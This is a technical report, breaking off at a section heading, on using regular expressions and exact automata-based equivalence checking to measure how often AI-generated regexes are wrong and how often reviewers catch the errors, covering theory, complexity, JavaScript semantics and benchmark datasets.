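# Generated regular expressions as a testbed for verifying AI-written code

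## Regular expressions and the three rates to be measured

A regular expression, or regex, is a short piece of code that describes a set of strings (sequences of characters). Programs use regexes to search text and to check input, such as a date typed into a form, and developers now often ask language models to write them. For a large class of regexes, though not for most code, a program can decide exactly whether two of them describe the same set of strings. A researcher who has a correct regex for a task can therefore check whether each regex a model writes for it is correct.

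Nobody knows the true number of errors in most AI-written code. Tests check a program's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs, and reviewers, whether human or model, miss errors. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 faults in a thousand generated functions. Those 12 may be nearly all the faults or a tenth of them, so the reviewer's detection rate is unknown. Experts can establish the total by labelling the errors themselves. But *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, coding and other fields, notes that accurate error labels for long pieces of reasoning are expensive and slow to produce. It also notes that research on overseeing AI has mostly measured whether a judge reached the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge found the real flaw.

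### How to read a regex

Most characters in a regex are literals, which stand for themselves: `cat` matches the string cat. A few characters have special jobs.

- In `gr(a|e)y` the vertical bar means a choice, so the regex matches gray and grey.
- In `ab*` the star means zero or more repetitions of whatever stands directly before it, so the regex matches a, ab, abb and so on. With parentheses, `(ab)*` repeats the pair and matches ab, abab and also the empty string.
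- In `[0-9]{4}` the square brackets are a character class, which matches any one of the characters it lists, and the number in braces is a count. The regex matches any four digits.

Some common shorthand: `+` means one or more, `?` means that the preceding item is optional, and `\d` means a digit.

A program can test whether a regex matches a whole string or any part of it, and the two tests often give different results. For example, `[0-9]{4}` matches all of 2026 but only part of 12026, so a whole-string test accepts only 2026, while a partial test accepts both. Programmers can require a whole-string match by adding two anchors, `^` for the start of the text and `$` for its end. In *Is Reuse All You Need?*, a comparison of ways to obtain a regex, Çakar, Burmane and colleagues (2025) score full and partial matching as separate kinds of task.

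This is enough notation to read a real specimen. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, give the regex that GPT-5 produced in September 2025 for checking dates of the form dd-mm-yyyy:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

The part before the first hyphen accepts 01 to 12 and the part after it accepts 01 to 31, so this regex expects the month before the day. It rejects 31-12-2025 and accepts 12-31-2025. A developer who tested it only on 05-06-2025 would see it pass and miss the error. When asked to rule out impossible dates as well, the model returned a pattern several times as long, which Prasad and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to be able to check by reading. That pattern is also wrong, because it lacks parentheses around the choice of days. A choice bar applies to everything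 on either side of it up to the nearest enclosing parenthesis, so the regex accepts the bare string 05 as a date.

Mistakes of this size matter because regexes are widely used. According to Çakar and colleagues, earlier surveys found regexes in more than a third of Python and JavaScript projects, and security engineers rely on them in web firewalls and intrusion detection. The short date regex is both too liberal and too conservative. A pattern that is too liberal lets malformed or malicious input through a check, and one that is too conservative turns away legitimate users.

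### The language of a regex, and where the theory stops

The set of all strings that a regex R matches is its language, written L(R). The mathematician Stephen Kleene's original regexes build up this set from single characters with three operations:

- L(RS) contains every string that consists of a string from L(R) followed by a string from L(S).
- L(R|S) is the union of L(R) and L(S).
- L(R*) contains every string that one can make by joining zero or more strings from L(R).

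Character classes, counts, `+` and `?` add convenience and no power: `R+`, for instance, is short for `RR*`.

Two regexes are equivalent if they have the same language, even if they are written differently. For example, `a(ba)*` and `(ab)*a` both match exactly `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. If two regexes are not equivalent, they have at least one distinguishing string, which one of them matches and the other does not. The string `ab` distinguishes `a(ba)*` from `a(a|b)*` because only the second matches it.

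Testing sample strings can miss one on which two regular expressions differ. For example, `a*` and `a{0,20}` agree on every string of up to 20 characters but differ on a string of 21 `a`s. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests automata written by language models on all strings up to a fixed length and a random sample of longer ones, but acknowledges that such finite testing cannot by itself establish equivalence.

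The exact method uses finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string letter by letter, moving between states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next letter always determine the next state. A DFA for `a(ba)*`, over the letters a and b, needs three states. From the start state, an a leads to the accepting state, and from there a b leads back to the start. Any other letter leads to a dead state, which the machine can't leave. The machine accepts aba because it ends in the accepting state, but rejects ab because it ends back at the start. Every regex of Kleene's kind has such a machine, so a program can compare two regexes by comparing their DFAs, which are finite even when the languages are infinite (the next section explains how).

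Most programming languages also support extended regexes, which notably add lookarounds and backreferences to the classical kind. A lookaround checks the text before or after a position without consuming it. For example, `(?=.*[0-9])[a-z0-9]{8}` matches eight lower-case letters or digits if a digit comes somewhere ahead. A backreference matches a repeat of text already matched, so `([ab]+)\1` matches any string of a's and b's followed by an exact copy of itself, such as abbabb. No finite automaton can recognise that language, because it would have to store a first half of any length using a fixed number of states.

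Extended features can also make matching harder. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) reports that lookaround alone does not change the complexity of matching. Backreferences make the problem NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. The two features together make it PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard.

Exact checking therefore works only for classical regexes and for extended ones that a program can translate into classical form. *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026), which presents a benchmark of regex editing, cites large surveys of real code in which fewer than 5 per cent of regexes use features such as lookaround and backreferences. If the same holds for the regexes people request from models, the restriction excludes few of them, although those few may well be the harder ones.

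### Three rates, and a worked example

Measuring AI-written regexes requires a right answer for each task, called the reference regex. The reference may not capture what the user wanted, which is a separate and serious problem. A generated regex is wrong if the software cannot read it as a regex or if it is not equivalent to the reference. Three rates describe what happens between the model and the finished program.

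The **error rate** is the share of generated regexes that are wrong.

The **subtle-bug rate** is the share of generated regexes that pass the given tests but are wrong or vulnerable to regular expression denial of service (ReDoS). In a ReDoS attack, a crafted input makes matching so slow that the program stops responding. A regex can have this defect even if it matches exactly the right strings.

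An overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept a generated regex, and the **detection rate** is the share of wrong regexes that the overseer rejects. An overseer who rejects everything scores 100 per cent, so the rate means little without the share of right regexes rejected.

The following table gives a hypothetical example with 100 generated regexes, a set of tests that agree with the reference, and one overseer who judges every regex.

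| Invented example | Number | Pass the tests | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong, fails a test | 22 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong, passes every test | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Right, but open to ReDoS | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Right and safe | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 34 |

The error rate is (8 + 22 + 15) / 100, or 45 per cent. The subtle-bug rate is (15 + 5) / 100, or 20 per cent of all the regexes. Subtle bugs make up 29 per cent of the 70 regexes that passed the tests, which may be the more useful figure for a developer whose tests have all passed. The overseer rejects 27 of the 45 wrong regexes, a detection rate of 60 per cent, and 6 of the 50 that are right and safe, or 12 per cent. The five regexes open to ReDoS should be counted separately, because they match the right strings but rejecting them is not a mistake.

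A researcher who had only the tests, and didn't know which regexes were right, would count 30 errors instead of 45. The overseer rejected 24 of those 30, so its detection rate would appear to be 80 per cent. Its other ten rejections would all look like false alarms, although four of them were justified. The researcher would also never see the row that matters most for safety, the 15 wrong regexes that passed every test, of which this overseer caught three.

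Recchia and colleagues complain that studies seldom establish whether a judge found the real flaw. Exact checking also helps with this problem, because a distinguishing string is a concrete example of the flaw. An overseer who rejects the short date regex because it doesn't match 31-12-2025 has found a real flaw, while one who rejects it because it allows the year 0000 has raised a different issue.

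### Who has proposed regexes as a testbed

Hahn and Han call regexes an "exceptionally well-suited testbed" for the symbolic reasoning of language models. They test manipulation, in which a model receives one or more existing regexes and an instruction to transform them, for example to join two and then repeat the result. The instruction is written in either English or a small formal notation and covers one to three operations. The benchmark has 1,000 such tasks, and a program compares the automaton of each answer with that of the target. Hahn and Han conclude that the models' failures are hard to detect without formal verification. This is plausible, but their study did not test it. They counted the outputs that failed to parse and those that parsed but were wrong, and no overseer tried to identify the failures.

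Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) use the same property for a different purpose in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*. They study how well models use feedback, which is difficult to do in ordinary programming because error messages and failed tests vary so much from task to task. Regexes give them what they call a "clean testbed". The model sees strings labelled as inside or outside an unknown language and proposes a regex. A checker that holds the target compares the two languages and, if they differ, returns strings that distinguish them, and the model tries again. Because the checker has the answer, this set-up also leaves out the overseer, who must accept or reject a regex without it.

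A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published study that measures all three rates on the same regexes. The closest is *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024), in which a program generates random regexes over the digits 0 and 1. A model describes each one in English and then, with its memory of the original cleared, writes a regex from its own description. A formal check determines whether the two regexes are equivalent, which gives an error rate. The study also had 17 models, including GPT-4o, judge whether GPT-4o's regexes were equivalent to the originals, which gives a form of detection rate. It has no subtle-bug rate because it did not run the regexes against tests that a wrong one might pass. Comparison with ordinary review is also limited, because the error rate mixes mistakes in describing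 with mistakes in writing, and the judging models could see the original, while an overseer usually has only a description.

Other studies cover either generating regexes or judging them. In *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran tests, automaton comparison and ReDoS detectors on the same generated regexes, ten for each of 762 tasks taken from a public library. Their results could be used to calculate an error rate and a subtle-bug rate, but no reviewer saw the regexes. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* (2024) also assesses the correctness of a large collection of generated regexes. Prasad and colleagues studied how accurately people pick the right regex from several candidates, with and without distinguishing strings. In *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns* (2022), 20 participants wrote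 regexes for five small tasks and then judged whether their own regex had a structure that can lead to slow matching. This measure, called detection effectiveness, does measure detection, but only for one kind of defect in regexes that people wrote themselves.

The figures for the three rates therefore come from different regexes, written by different models and people for different tasks. Multiplying the error rate from one study by the share of errors missed in another does not give the share of regexes that are wrong and still reach a finished program. The wrong regexes that reviewers saw in one study may be much easier or much harder to spot than those a model would have given them.

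## How a program decides whether two regular expressions are equivalent

To compare two regexes, a program turns each into a finite automaton. It then combines the two automata into a third, which accepts exactly the strings on which the regexes disagree. If the third automaton accepts no strings, the regexes are equivalent. Otherwise, the shortest string it accepts is a distinguishing string.

The regexes `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?` and `((a|b)b)+`, from a user study discussed later, are short enough to compare by hand. Both match one or more two-letter blocks, each ending in b, but the first also allows one extra letter at the end.

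### From a regex to a deterministic automaton

The program starts with a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which may have several possible moves for the same letter. An NFA accepts a string if at least one choice of moves ends in an accepting state. It is easy to build from a regex, because a choice bar becomes a fork and a star becomes a loop. The longer regex needs four states:

- State 0 is the start. Either letter leads to state 1.
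- State 1 comes halfway through a block. Only b leads on, to state 2.
- State 2 comes at the end of a block and accepts. Either letter leads to state 1, as the start of another block, or to state 3, as the extra letter.
- State 3 accepts and has no further moves.

After ab, the NFA has two possible moves on the next letter, but a DFA can have only one. The program therefore builds a DFA whose states are sets of NFA states, each containing every state the NFA could be in at that point. A set accepts if any state in it accepts. For the longer regex, the sets are {0}, {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and the empty set, which serves as the dead state, so its DFA has five states. The shorter regex's NFA has no state 3 and never has more than one possible move on a letter, so its DFA needs only four states.

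### The automaton of disagreements

The program now runs both DFAs side by side on the same letters. Their states could form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, but only five of these can occur:

| Pair | Read so far | Next on a | Next on b | Longer regex | Shorter regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | B | B | Rejects | Rejects |
| B | One letter | E | C | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Whole blocks | D | D | Accepts | Accepts |
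| D | Whole blocks and one more letter | E | C | Accepts | Rejects |
| E | An a in a place that needs b | E | E | Rejects | Rejects |

The combined automaton accepts in any state where exactly one of the two regexes accepts, which here is only D. To find out whether any string leads to D, the program searches outward from A, first with one letter, then with two, and so on. It reaches D after three letters, and if it tries a before b, it finds the string aba. The longer regex matches aba as the block ab followed by an extra a, and the shorter one rejects it.

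If no reachable pair had shown a disagreement, the search would have run out of new pairs and the program would have reported that the regexes are equivalent. That verdict would cover infinitely many strings, because every string, however long, leads to one of the pairs in the table. The number of pairs also limits the length of the shortest distinguishing string. A shortest path never visits a pair twice, so for DFAs with m and n states the string has fewer than m × n letters. The earlier regexes `a*` and `a{0,20}` reach this limit. Over the single letter a, their DFAs have 1 and 22 states, and the shortest distinguishing string has 21 letters.

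Another way to finish the comparison, and the usual one, is to shrink each DFA to the smallest equivalent DFA and check whether the two results are the same apart from the names of their states, as *Antimirov and Mosses's rewrite system revisited* describes. This works because every regular language has only one smallest DFA. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) recommends an algorithm that John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published in 1971, which skips the shrinking and takes almost linear time in the size of the DFAs. It treats the two start states as equivalent. Whenever it treats two states as equivalent, it must do the same for the states that each letter leads to from them. If this groups an accepting state with a rejecting one, the regexes differ.

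A yes-or-no answer is enough to compute an error rate, but it doesn't explain the errors. Liu and colleagues build a separate difference automaton for each direction, one for strings that the generated regex wrongly rejects and one for strings that it wrongly accepts. In the worked example, if the shorter regex is the reference, the longer one wrongly accepts some strings but never wrongly rejects any. Liu and colleagues also group letters that lead to the same state, so that `[ab]b[ab]` can stand for all four of the shortest distinguishing strings (aba, abb, bba and bbb).

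### How far apart two regexes are

A regex that gets one string wrong and a regex that gets everything wrong both count as not equivalent. Liu and colleagues therefore also use a graded distance, which they call the Diff Ratio. For regexes R and S and a length limit N, it is

distance = (number of strings of length up to N that exactly one of R and S accepts) / (number of strings of length up to N that at least one of them accepts).

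For the worked example with a limit of five letters, the counts are:

| Length | Both accept | Only the longer regex accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

Eighteen strings match at least one regex, and 12 of these match only one, so the distance is 12/18, or about 0.67. A program can get these counts without listing the strings by counting paths through the combined automaton, one length at a time.

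The distance depends on the limit. The same pair has a distance of 4/10 with a limit of four and zero with a limit of two, although the regexes are not equivalent. The distance is exactly two thirds at every odd limit from three upwards, and approaches one half as even limits increase. It is very close to one half at 32, the limit Liu and colleagues use to plot their learning curves. Longer strings dominate the count because there are more of them, even if nobody would type them.

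The distance also doesn't measure how serious an error is. GPT-5's short date regex, which has day and month in the wrong order, is at a distance of 0.76 from the same regex with the order corrected. Another date regex might be wrong only in accepting 30 and 31 February and the 31st of April, June, September and November. Ignoring leap years, its distance from a correct regex is 6/372, or less than 0.02. A study that treated small distances as nearly right would pass this regex, and a program that relied on it might then crash on 31 April.

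### What the check costs

Every step of the procedure is quick except the one from NFA to DFA. An NFA with n states has 2^n sets of states, and for some regexes the DFA needs about that many states. The standard example is the language of strings of a's and b's whose n-th letter from the end is a. The regex `(a|b)*a(a|b){2}` describes it for n = 3.

An NFA for this language needs only n + 1 states. It loops on the start state, guesses at some a that this is the n-th letter from the end, and then counts off the remaining n − 1 letters. A DFA cannot guess, so its state has to record the last n letters it has read. Suppose that two strings of n letters differ at position i, where one has an a and the other a b. Adding the same i − 1 letters to both makes position i the n-th from the end, so the DFA must accept one string and reject the other. The original strings must therefore lead to different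 states. There are 2^n strings of n letters, so the DFA needs at least 2^n states, which is 8 for n = 3, about a thousand for n = 10 and about a billion for n = 30.

An ordinary-looking regex can have a very large DFA. With partial matching over the letters a and b, `a[ab]{9}$` matches strings with an a in the tenth place from the end. Its DFA has 1,024 states, which a computer can handle easily. Changing the 9 to 29 raises that to about a billion, too many for most computers.

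Some algorithms can avoid building the whole DFA, but no known algorithm is fast on every input. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973 that deciding whether two classical regexes are equivalent is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though it may take a very long time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all the others.

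The difficulty also depends on which operators the regexes can use. Stockmeyer, in *The Complexity of Decision Problems in Automata Theory and Logic*, added a squaring operator, which is the same as the count `{2}`, and proved that the comparison can then require exponential memory, even though counts don't let regexes describe any new sets of strings. Each nested `{2}` doubles the length, so `((a{2}){2}){2}` matches eight a's, and ten nested counts match 1,024. According to *On Practical Regular Expressions* (2014), an operator for intersection, which requires two patterns to match the same string, also makes the problem complete for exponential space. Complement, which matches whatever a pattern does not, makes the comparison even harder. Stockmeyer proved that with choice, concatenation and complement alone, no fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so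 on) bounds the time or memory needed.

Stockmeyer himself wrote that the inputs that cause these worst cases might be so large that they never occur in practice, and called this an important issue. Most regexes that check a format require a program to remember little. The short date regex has a smallest DFA of only 15 states, because earlier characters affect what can come next only through the current field. The languages that Liu and colleagues chose for their experiments have smallest DFAs of three to nine states, even though one of their two notations includes intersection and complement. In an old newsgroup thread, *Re: Regular expressions; cannonical form and reducer?*, Paul warned about the exponential growth, and John replied in an editor's note that it "just doesn't happen on useful expressions". John's reply is an opinion based on experience with compiler tools, not a measurement,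 but it fits these examples.

### Derivatives and symbolic automata

Two refinements make the check practical for a wider range of regexes. The first works on the regexes directly. The derivative of a regex by the letter `a` is a regex that matches whatever can follow an initial `a`, so the derivative of `ab*` by `a` is `b*`. Two regexes are equivalent if both match the empty string or neither does, and the same holds for their derivatives by each letter, the derivatives of those derivatives, and so on. A program can follow these pairs of derivatives as it follows pairs of DFA states, creating only the ones it needs.

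*Kleene Algebra* (2025) illustrates the approach with `(a|b)*` and `(a*b)*a*`, which both match every string of a's and b's. Both match the empty string. The derivative of `(a|b)*` by either letter is `(a|b)*` again, and the derivative of `(a*b)*a*` by b is also unchanged. Its derivative by a is `a*b(a*b)*a*|a*`, which is `(a*b)*a*` with the outer star unrolled once. Both letters therefore lead the program back to the pair it started with, so the regexes are equivalent. *Kleene Algebra* calls such a proof a bisimulation up to congruence, meaning that the program may use algebraic laws and the pairs already on its list to skip a pair that adds nothing.

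Symbolic automata handle large alphabets by labeling each move with a set of characters, such as `[0-9]`. Text has many thousands of possible characters, so a separate move for each would be wasteful. For the short date regex, a program needs to tell apart only seven groups: the hyphen, 0, 1, 2, 3, the digits from 4 to 9, and everything else.

The largest test of such methods in this report comes from *A Symbolic Decision Procedure for Symbolic Alternating Finite Automata* (2016), whose new algorithm combines symbolic moves with a bisimulation up to congruence. The paper compares it with a more conventional symbolic algorithm on more than 30,000 equivalence checks. Only the new algorithm finished within the time limit in 2,292 checks, and only the conventional one did in 997, so the choice of algorithm determined whether about a tenth of the checks produced an answer. Neither algorithm was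 better in every respect. In one batch, where the experiment forced the compared languages to be equal, the new algorithm was faster in only about 20 per cent of cases but timed out 492 fewer times.

An equivalence check that times out doesn't establish whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Counting timeouts as wrong answers inflates the model's error rate, and leaving them out may remove the most complicated regexes from the sample. Running two different algorithms on each pair reduces the number of timeouts.

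### Backreferences and lookahead

Freydenberger (2011), in *Extended Regular Expressions*, proved that equivalence is undecidable for regexes with backreferences, which means no program can give the right answer for every pair. This is true even if the regexes use only a single capture. *Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2019) adds that the problem remains undecidable even with a limit on how many times a regex refers back to that capture.

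If a generated regex contains a backreference, no program can decide in general whether it is equivalent to a reference regex, even one as simple as `(a|b)*`. The journal version of *Extended Regular Expressions* proves that universality, the question of whether a regex matches every string, is undecidable for regexes with backreferences. Over the letters a and b, a regex is universal exactly when it is equivalent to `(a|b)*`.

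Some regexes with backreferences do have a classical equivalent. Freydenberger gives an example, written in ordinary notation as `[ab]*([ab]+)\1[ab]*`, which matches any string of a's and b's in which some piece of text occurs twice in a row. Every string of four or more a's and b's contains such a repetition, so the regex matches every string of a's and b's except seven (the empty string, a, b, ab, ba, aba and bab), and a classical regex can easily describe that set. However, Freydenberger also proved that no program can always tell whether a classical equivalent exists, so a researcher can use a tool to find and translate only some of these regexes.

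A program can still test whether a regex with backreferences matches a given string, though this may take a long time. To compare two such regexes, it can try all strings in order of length until it finds one that only one of the regexes matches. It will eventually find such a string if the regexes differ, but the search never ends if they are equivalent. A study could therefore prove many generated regexes with backreferences wrong, but it could not always prove that a correct one is correct. A long search that found no difference would be inconclusive.

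Restricting the regexes can make equivalence decidable again. Freydenberger and Schmid (2018), in *Deterministic Regular Expressions With Back-References*, consider regexes in which a reader going from left to right always knows which part of the regex the next character belongs to. An example is `([ab]*)c\1`, where the c marks the end of the captured text. Equivalence of such regexes is decidable in PSPACE if no capture or backreference is under a star. In `([ab]*)\1`, which has no marker, the reader cannot tell where the captured text ends, and this freedom makes the general problem undecidable.

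Lookahead causes much less difficulty. *A Complete Propositional Dynamic Logic for Regular Expressions with Lookahead* (Nakamura, 2026) proves that equivalence of classical regexes with lookahead added is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for classical regexes alone. Some lookaheads are easy to handle. Under whole-string matching, the earlier example `(?=.*[0-9])[a-z0-9]{8}` combines two conditions, so a program can build one DFA for each, run them side by side, and accept when both accept.

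If two classical regexes are equivalent, replacing one letter with another in both always leaves them equivalent, but this can fail for regexes with lookahead. In Nakamura's example, `((?!ab)(a|b))*` uses a negative lookahead, `(?!ab)`, which requires that the next two characters are not ab. The regex matches exactly the strings in which no b directly follows an a, so it is equivalent to `b*a*`. Replacing b with a in both gives `((?!aa)(a|a))*`, which matches only the empty string and a, and `a*a*`, which matches any number of a's. A testbed needs only ordinary equivalence; deciding whether two regexes stay equivalent under every replacement is EXPTIME-complete, so some inputs need exponential time.

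### When the same language is not enough

So far, two regexes have counted as equivalent if they accept the same strings. That is enough for validating a form, but programs also use regexes to find and extract text, where it matters which part of the text the regex matches. For example, `a|ab` and `ab|a` accept the same strings, but when JavaScript searches the text `ab`, the first returns `a` and the second returns `ab`, because JavaScript tries the left branch of a choice first. Regexes can also differ in what their capture groups match. These are the parts in parentheses whose matches a program can read afterwards.

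*Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (Barrière, Deng and Pit-Claudel, 2026) defines this behaviour exactly. The official JavaScript standard takes more than 30 pages to specify regexes. Barrière and colleagues reduce the core to 21 rules and prove, with the proof checker Rocq, that the rules agree with an earlier line-by-line translation of the standard. The rules describe all the ways a regex can match from a given position, in JavaScript's order of priority.

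They use this definition to distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two regexes are observationally equivalent if they return the same result on every input, and contextually equivalent if one can replace the other inside any larger regex without changing the result. For example, `(|a)` and `(|b)` are observationally equivalent because JavaScript prefers the empty left branch, so both always return an empty match. But they are not contextually equivalent, because `c(|a)c` matches "cac" and `c(|b)c` does not. Barrière and colleagues test contextual equivalence by comparing the full ordered lists of possible matches after removing later duplicates. They also require both regexes to define the same capture groups.

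By this stricter standard, some familiar laws fail. In textbook algebra, the distributive law makes `(a|ab)(c|b)` equal to `(a|ab)c|(a|ab)b`, and the two have the same language. But on the text `abc`, JavaScript returns `ab` for the first and `abc` for the second. Barrière and colleagues also found that some lookaround equivalences from a 2024 paper by Konstantinos Mamouras and Agnishom Chattopadhyay do not hold in JavaScript. They are correct for the regexes that paper covers, which have no backreferences. In JavaScript, swapping two lookaheads can change the result if one captures text that the other refers to. For example, `(?=(a))(?=a\1)a` does not match the string `a`, because the second lookahead needs another `a`. Swapping the lookaheads makes the regex match, because in JavaScript a backreference to a group that has not captured anything matches the empty string.

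Similar mistakes get into working software. The JavaScript library regexp-tree shortens regexes by merging neighbouring repetitions of the same pattern, so that, for instance, an optional copy followed by a required one becomes "one or two copies". Barrière and colleagues considered the possible combinations of repetition types, in both directions of reading, and found that eight of 14 merges are correct. They reported the errors to the library's maintainers. A small case shows what goes wrong. On the text aba, `(?:a|ab)?(?:a|ab)` returns all of aba, while the merged `(?:a|ab){1,2}` takes the first a, finds no second copy after it, and stops there. (The `?:` only means that the parentheses don't capture anything.)

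The Rocq definitions let a person prove or disprove a given equivalence, but they don't provide a program that decides every pair. No such program can exist for the full JavaScript language because of backreferences. A study that relies on language equivalence should therefore limit its claims to tasks that only require accepting or rejecting whole strings. In an extraction task, such a study would count `a|ab` as correct when the reference is `ab|a`, and its error rate would be too low.

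### Dialects and engine bugs

The result also depends on the regex engine, the software that does the matching. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (Çakar, Lee and Davis, 2026) surveys 22 engines and notes that no common specification governs them. Many follow either POSIX, an operating-system standard, or PCRE, a library modelled on the language Perl. Among the matches that start furthest to the left, POSIX requires the longest, while PCRE returns the first it finds, trying alternatives from left to right. On the text `ab`, `a|ab` therefore matches `ab` under POSIX and `a` under PCRE. The paper also cites earlier work in which many regexes behaved differently across programming languages that accepted them.

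Theoretical results can miss such details. In JavaScript, once a lookahead has succeeded, the engine does not go back into it to try another option. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* points out that `(?=(a|ab))\1c` therefore finds nothing in the text `abc`. The lookahead captures `a`, the backreference matches that `a`, and the next character is `b` instead of `c`. An engine that could return to the lookahead and capture `ab` would find a match. The paper adapts an earlier proof to JavaScript, and that proof used an idealised language that allows such backtracking.

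Even with a fixed dialect, the engine may have bugs. Çakar, Lee and Davis analysed 1,007 bugs in 11 engines and classed 35 per cent as semantic, meaning that the engine gives a wrong result without crashing. Developers learned of 82 per cent of the bugs from user reports rather than from their own tests. If a study judges a regex by running it on test strings, a semantic bug could make a correct regex look wrong, or vice versa. Comparing automata doesn't use the engine, but the program that translates regexes into automata can have its own bugs and must follow the right dialect.

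Equivalent regexes can help find these bugs. `(a*)*` matches the same strings as `a*`, so an engine that gives different results for them when it tests whole strings must be wrong on at least one, whatever its dialect. Çakar, Lee and Davis collected 16 such relations from the algebra of regexes and are building a tool that tests engines against them. Testers need to choose relations with some care, because a law like distributivity preserves the accepted strings but can change the text a search returns.

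Hahn and Han cite a figure of under 5 per cent for the share of regexes in real code that use extended features. Exact checking can still handle some of these, since lookahead without captures remains decidable, and the share with backreferences must be smaller. But the figure doesn't measure how many regexes have users who depend on capture groups or on which match comes first, and a literature search up to December 2026 found no measurement of those. They could easily outnumber the regexes with backreferences, since extracting text is one of the main uses of regexes.

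## What a generated regular expression is compared with

An equivalence check proves that a generated regex agrees with the reference regex, but not that either describes what the user wanted. If the reference is wrong, or if the request could reasonably mean something else, the check can count a good answer as an error. The measured error rate therefore depends on where the references come from. Some researchers build them by applying known operations to known regexes. Others pair regexes with descriptions that people write, or collect regexes that programmers have published.

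### Targets built by construction

Hahn and Han's regex-editing benchmark starts from simple random regexes. A program picks operations at random (union, intersection, concatenation, complement, star or a numeric repetition), applies them in order and stores the result as the target. Of the 1,000 tasks, 671 use one operation, 182 use two and 147 use three.

The target is exact because nobody had to interpret a request to write it. If the two starting regexes are `a` and `b`, an instruction to concatenate them and apply the star to "the whole result" gives `(ab)*`, and a model that answers `ab*` is wrong. The English can still be ambiguous. Hahn and Han deliberately allow loose wording such as "it", and if the instruction said only to apply the star to "it", `ab*` would be a defensible answer. The benchmark's formal notation removes this ambiguity.

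The drawback is that few developers make requests like these. The instructions state how to build the regex, while a developer usually states which strings to accept and lets the model work out the regex. The random regexes over 0 and 1 that Karia and colleagues used are equally exact and artificial.

### Descriptions paired with regexes

Three older datasets pair regexes with English descriptions. The table compares them with a small set of real requests from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The figures come from *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

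| Dataset | Descriptions | Average words | Written first | Who wrote the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB13 | 824 | 8 | Description | Crowd workers, from their own ideas |
| NL-RX | 10,000 | 12 | Regex | Crowd workers, rewording a program's English |
| StructuredRegex | 3,520 | 33 | Regex | Crowd workers, looking at a diagram |
| Stack Overflow | 62 | 25 | Description | People asking for help |

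The KB13 dataset comes from *Using Semantic Unification to Generate Regular Expressions from Natural Language* (Kushman and Barzilay, 2013). Kushman and Barzilay asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to invent queries that pick lines out of a file, such as "three letter word starting with 'X'". Freelance programmers then wrote a regex for each query, so each reference records how a programmer understood someone else's sentence. Later papers also give the number of pairs as 814 or 834.

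*Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) built the NL-RX dataset by starting with the regexes instead of the descriptions, because few crowd workers can write regexes. A program generated random regexes from a small grammar in which every rule has a matching English phrase, and workers then reworded the stiff English that resulted. This is cheap, but nobody checked that the random regexes made sense. *Sketch-Driven Regular Expression Generation from Natural Language and Examples* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that about 15 per cent of them match no string at all. For lines with words "containing a vowel and a number", for instance, the reference requires a single character to be both a vowel and a digit. A model is therefore scored as wrong if it gives a sensible answer to this request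 and as right if it returns a regex that matches nothing.

Whether other NL-RX references fit their descriptions depends on the matching convention. One description asks for "lines that do not contain words that begin with a capital letter", and its reference is `~(\b([A-Z])(.*)\b)`, where `~` means complement and `\b` marks the edge of a word. This regex correctly rejects the line "the Cat" if the part after `~` may match anywhere in the line, but wrongly accepts it if that part must match the whole line.

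Ye and colleagues tried to get closer to real requests with StructuredRegex, a dataset they published in 2020. Its 1,200 regexes come from a richer grammar based on Stack Overflow posts. By their count, this grammar covers 80 per cent of the real regexes in their Stack Overflow set, compared with 24 per cent for the NL-RX grammar. A program drew each regex as a diagram of labelled blocks so that workers would describe it in their own words. Each worker also had to supply a string that the regex matches, which filtered out some misunderstandings. The resulting descriptions are more natural but also vaguer. In samples of 150, Ye and colleagues found clear ambiguity in 20.6 per cent of the StructuredRegex descriptions and 2.3 per cent of those from NL-RX.

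They also estimated how many of their own tasks are solvable. Of 100 tasks that their model got wrong, 78 had descriptions that covered every part of the target. Some of the other 22 descriptions left out that a part was optional, or confused two similar characters. The dataset's example strings could make up for the faults in nine of the 22, which left about 13 tasks that were hard to solve. From this they estimated human performance at around 90 per cent. The first author, who knew what kinds of regex to expect, matched the reference on 95 of 100 random tasks. If a model scored 95 per cent on this dataset, some or all of its remaining errors might come from faults in the descriptions.

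### Regexes that programmers published

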